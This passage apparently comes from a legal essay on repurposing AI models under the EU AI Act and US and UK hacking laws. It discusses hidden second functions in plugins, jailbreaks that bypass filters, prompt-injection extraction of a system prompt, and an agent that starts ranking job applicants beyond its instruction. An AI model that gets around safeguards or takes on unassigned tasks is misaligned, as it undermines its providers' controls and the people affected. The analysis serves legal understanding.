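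The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when they assess risks. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. High-risk systems are those used in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment, education and biometrics, or in certain regulated products. They need a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements for its stated purpose.

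Under the AI Act, someone other than the original provider can take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. The current text, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, applies this to anyone who makes a system high-risk by modifying its intended purpose. If the system was already high-risk, the duties pass to anyone who substantially modifies it while it remains high-risk. The wording includes any "other third-party", so it could in principle cover an outsider who repurposes a model through a service, provided a regulator found out.

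In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and builds a tool to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has made no technical change to the chatbot. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider if it gives all its employees a general assistant and some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Schnurr points out that such an assistant never had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed purpose to compare this use against. Treating such light assistance as a change of purpose would make many ordinary employers providers. Otherwise, a company could do much of a recruitment tool's work through a general assistant without the corresponding duties. The paper is part of a series whose supporters include Apple, Booking.com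 and Microsoft.

A software agent with access to a company's systems might start sorting job applicants because doing so helps it carry out a broader instruction. Schnurr argues that Article 25 fits such cases poorly because it assumes that a person decided to change the system's purpose.

The original provider is no longer responsible for the changed system but must help the new provider. Under amendments of July 2026, this help includes documentation, known failure modes and "targeted technical access" for testing, so the law requires access that a security team might prefer to restrict. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

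The law is harder to apply to suppliers of components. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its models, tools or components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. But it exempts components made publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. Many of the steering vectors and plugins shared online presumably qualify, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues and Yan and colleagues showed how to hide a second purpose in such files.

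### An emotion-recognition model that identifies people

In the earlier example, an owner buys an approved emotion model for security cameras and reads identities from its activations. Emotion recognition is on the Act's high-risk list, and the Act bans it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, so the approved use would have to be elsewhere, perhaps in a shop. Because the system is already high-risk, the rule about systems that become high-risk does not apply. The outcome therefore depends on whether the owner has made a substantial modification.

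The Act's definition of a substantial modification covers a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. In Schnurr's closest example, a retailer bought a tool to rank outside applicants, then reconfigured it to judge its own employees for promotion, with new data and a new function for analysing video. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. The camera owner could reply that nothing in the emotion system has changed.

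That defence is weaker than it sounds, because the model, the second program and the collection of reference faces together form a system for identifying people at a distance, which is a separate entry on the high-risk list. Anyone who assembles such a system and puts it into service under their own name could be its provider even if Article 25 did not apply. Some uses would also be illegal. The Act prohibits sorting individuals by biometric data to infer their race, and it allows the police to identify people in public in real time only in narrow exceptions.

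The dates matter a good deal at present:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on systems that generate intimate or child abuse imagery |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the listed high-risk uses, including biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

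These come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026. The amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk dates, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. In December 2026 the camera owner must therefore comply with the prohibitions and the EU's data-protection rules, which restrict the use of biometric data to identify people, but not yet with the duties of a high-risk provider.

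Since Ghorbel and colleagues published their attack in 2024, the vendor of the emotion model has had a harder time claiming that nobody could foresee this misuse. But even if the vendor had foreseen it, it would not necessarily have known how to prevent it, because both remedies that Ghorbel and colleagues tried had serious drawbacks.

As written, the Act therefore covers this case better than Ghorbel and colleagues suggest. Their objection still applies to enforcement, because an assessor compares a system with its stated purpose, and the owner did not write that statement or anything else that would mention the second program.

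The newest prohibitions are the clearest case of legislators making a provider responsible for a task it did not intend. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids selling a system that is meant to generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also forbids selling a system for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures against them. Under the recitals, these measures must take account of foreseeable ways around them that don't involve significant technical modification, which would seem to include jailbreaks in ordinary language. The measures suggested in the recitals include output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. A deployer who circumvents a provider's measures to make such images also breaks the law. Few other unintended tasks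 could be treated this way, because legislators could name this one in advance and an inspector can recognise the result on sight. Neither is true when, for example, a classifier is repurposed to read digits and gives its answers as animal labels.

### Whether permitted queries can be hacking

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It clearly covers someone who uses a stolen API key. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group under this law in Virginia, alleging that its members had used keys stolen from customers to reach Microsoft's OpenAI service, bypassed its filters to make harmful images, and sold access to others.

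Repurposing through permitted queries is different, because the owner invites the public to send them. The Supreme Court considered a similar distinction in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to search for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under its "gates-up-or-down" approach, a user either may or may not access a part of a computer, whatever the motive. The majority feared that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". By that reasoning, someone who asks a food chatbot for Python code is using permitted access for a purpose the owner does not welcome.

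Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) had examined the question for machine learning shortly before, in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, which analysed reprogramming among other attacks. They found that lower courts disagreed so much about the statute that the same attack might be an offence in one part of the country and lawful in another. They predicted a narrow ruling and favoured one, arguing that security improves when researchers can test systems without fear of prosecution.

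The ruling left room for the opposite argument, because the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. If a policy can, an explicit rule that a chatbot is for food orders only might be enough. Notice also matters. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms was not by itself an offence, but that a company which continued after a formal letter told it to stop had acted without authorisation. Chipotle's users would be in a weaker position if they had found a new way in after the company shut out their tool. Someone who connects software directly to a server that the owner meant people to reach only through a chat window would also be in a weaker position, though it is debatable whether an undocumented connection is a closed gate.

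The statute's fraud offence does not apply if the only thing obtained is the use of the computer and that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year. A person who replaced a $20 monthly subscription with Chipotle's chatbot would save $240 a year. The $100,000 bills that Google warned of far exceed the limit, but they involve stolen access, where the lack of authorisation is rarely in doubt.

British law gives an owner somewhat stronger arguments. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question". In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had flooded a former employer's server with millions of e-mails. The High Court accepted that anyone with an e-mail server consents to receiving e-mail, but held that this consent did not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. The charity could similarly argue that it consented to receiving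 photographs of animals, not framed digits. The stranger could reply that Lennon meant to disrupt a service, whereas the classifier kept working for everyone else.

None of those rulings concerned an AI model, but a lawsuit from February 2025 does. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical question-answering service for doctors, accused a competitor, Pathway Medical, of using prompt injection to extract its system prompt. The complaint relied partly on the hacking statute, but it also alleged that the defendants had gained access with a doctor's identification number that was not theirs. The case is therefore a poor test of whether permitted queries can violate the statute, and it concerns extracting a prompt rather than making a model do another task.

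The Instagram takeovers raise less doubt, even though the hackers only sent polite messages to a chatbot. Each account belonged to somebody else, so entering it was unauthorised however the hackers obtained the reset link. A different part of the US statute covers sending code that intentionally causes damage. It might apply to a supplier who hides a second function in a plugin, if a court accepted that an unwanted advertisement or a weakened refusal is damage. An owner who repurposes its own model commits no offence of this kind, because the owner decides which access is authorised.
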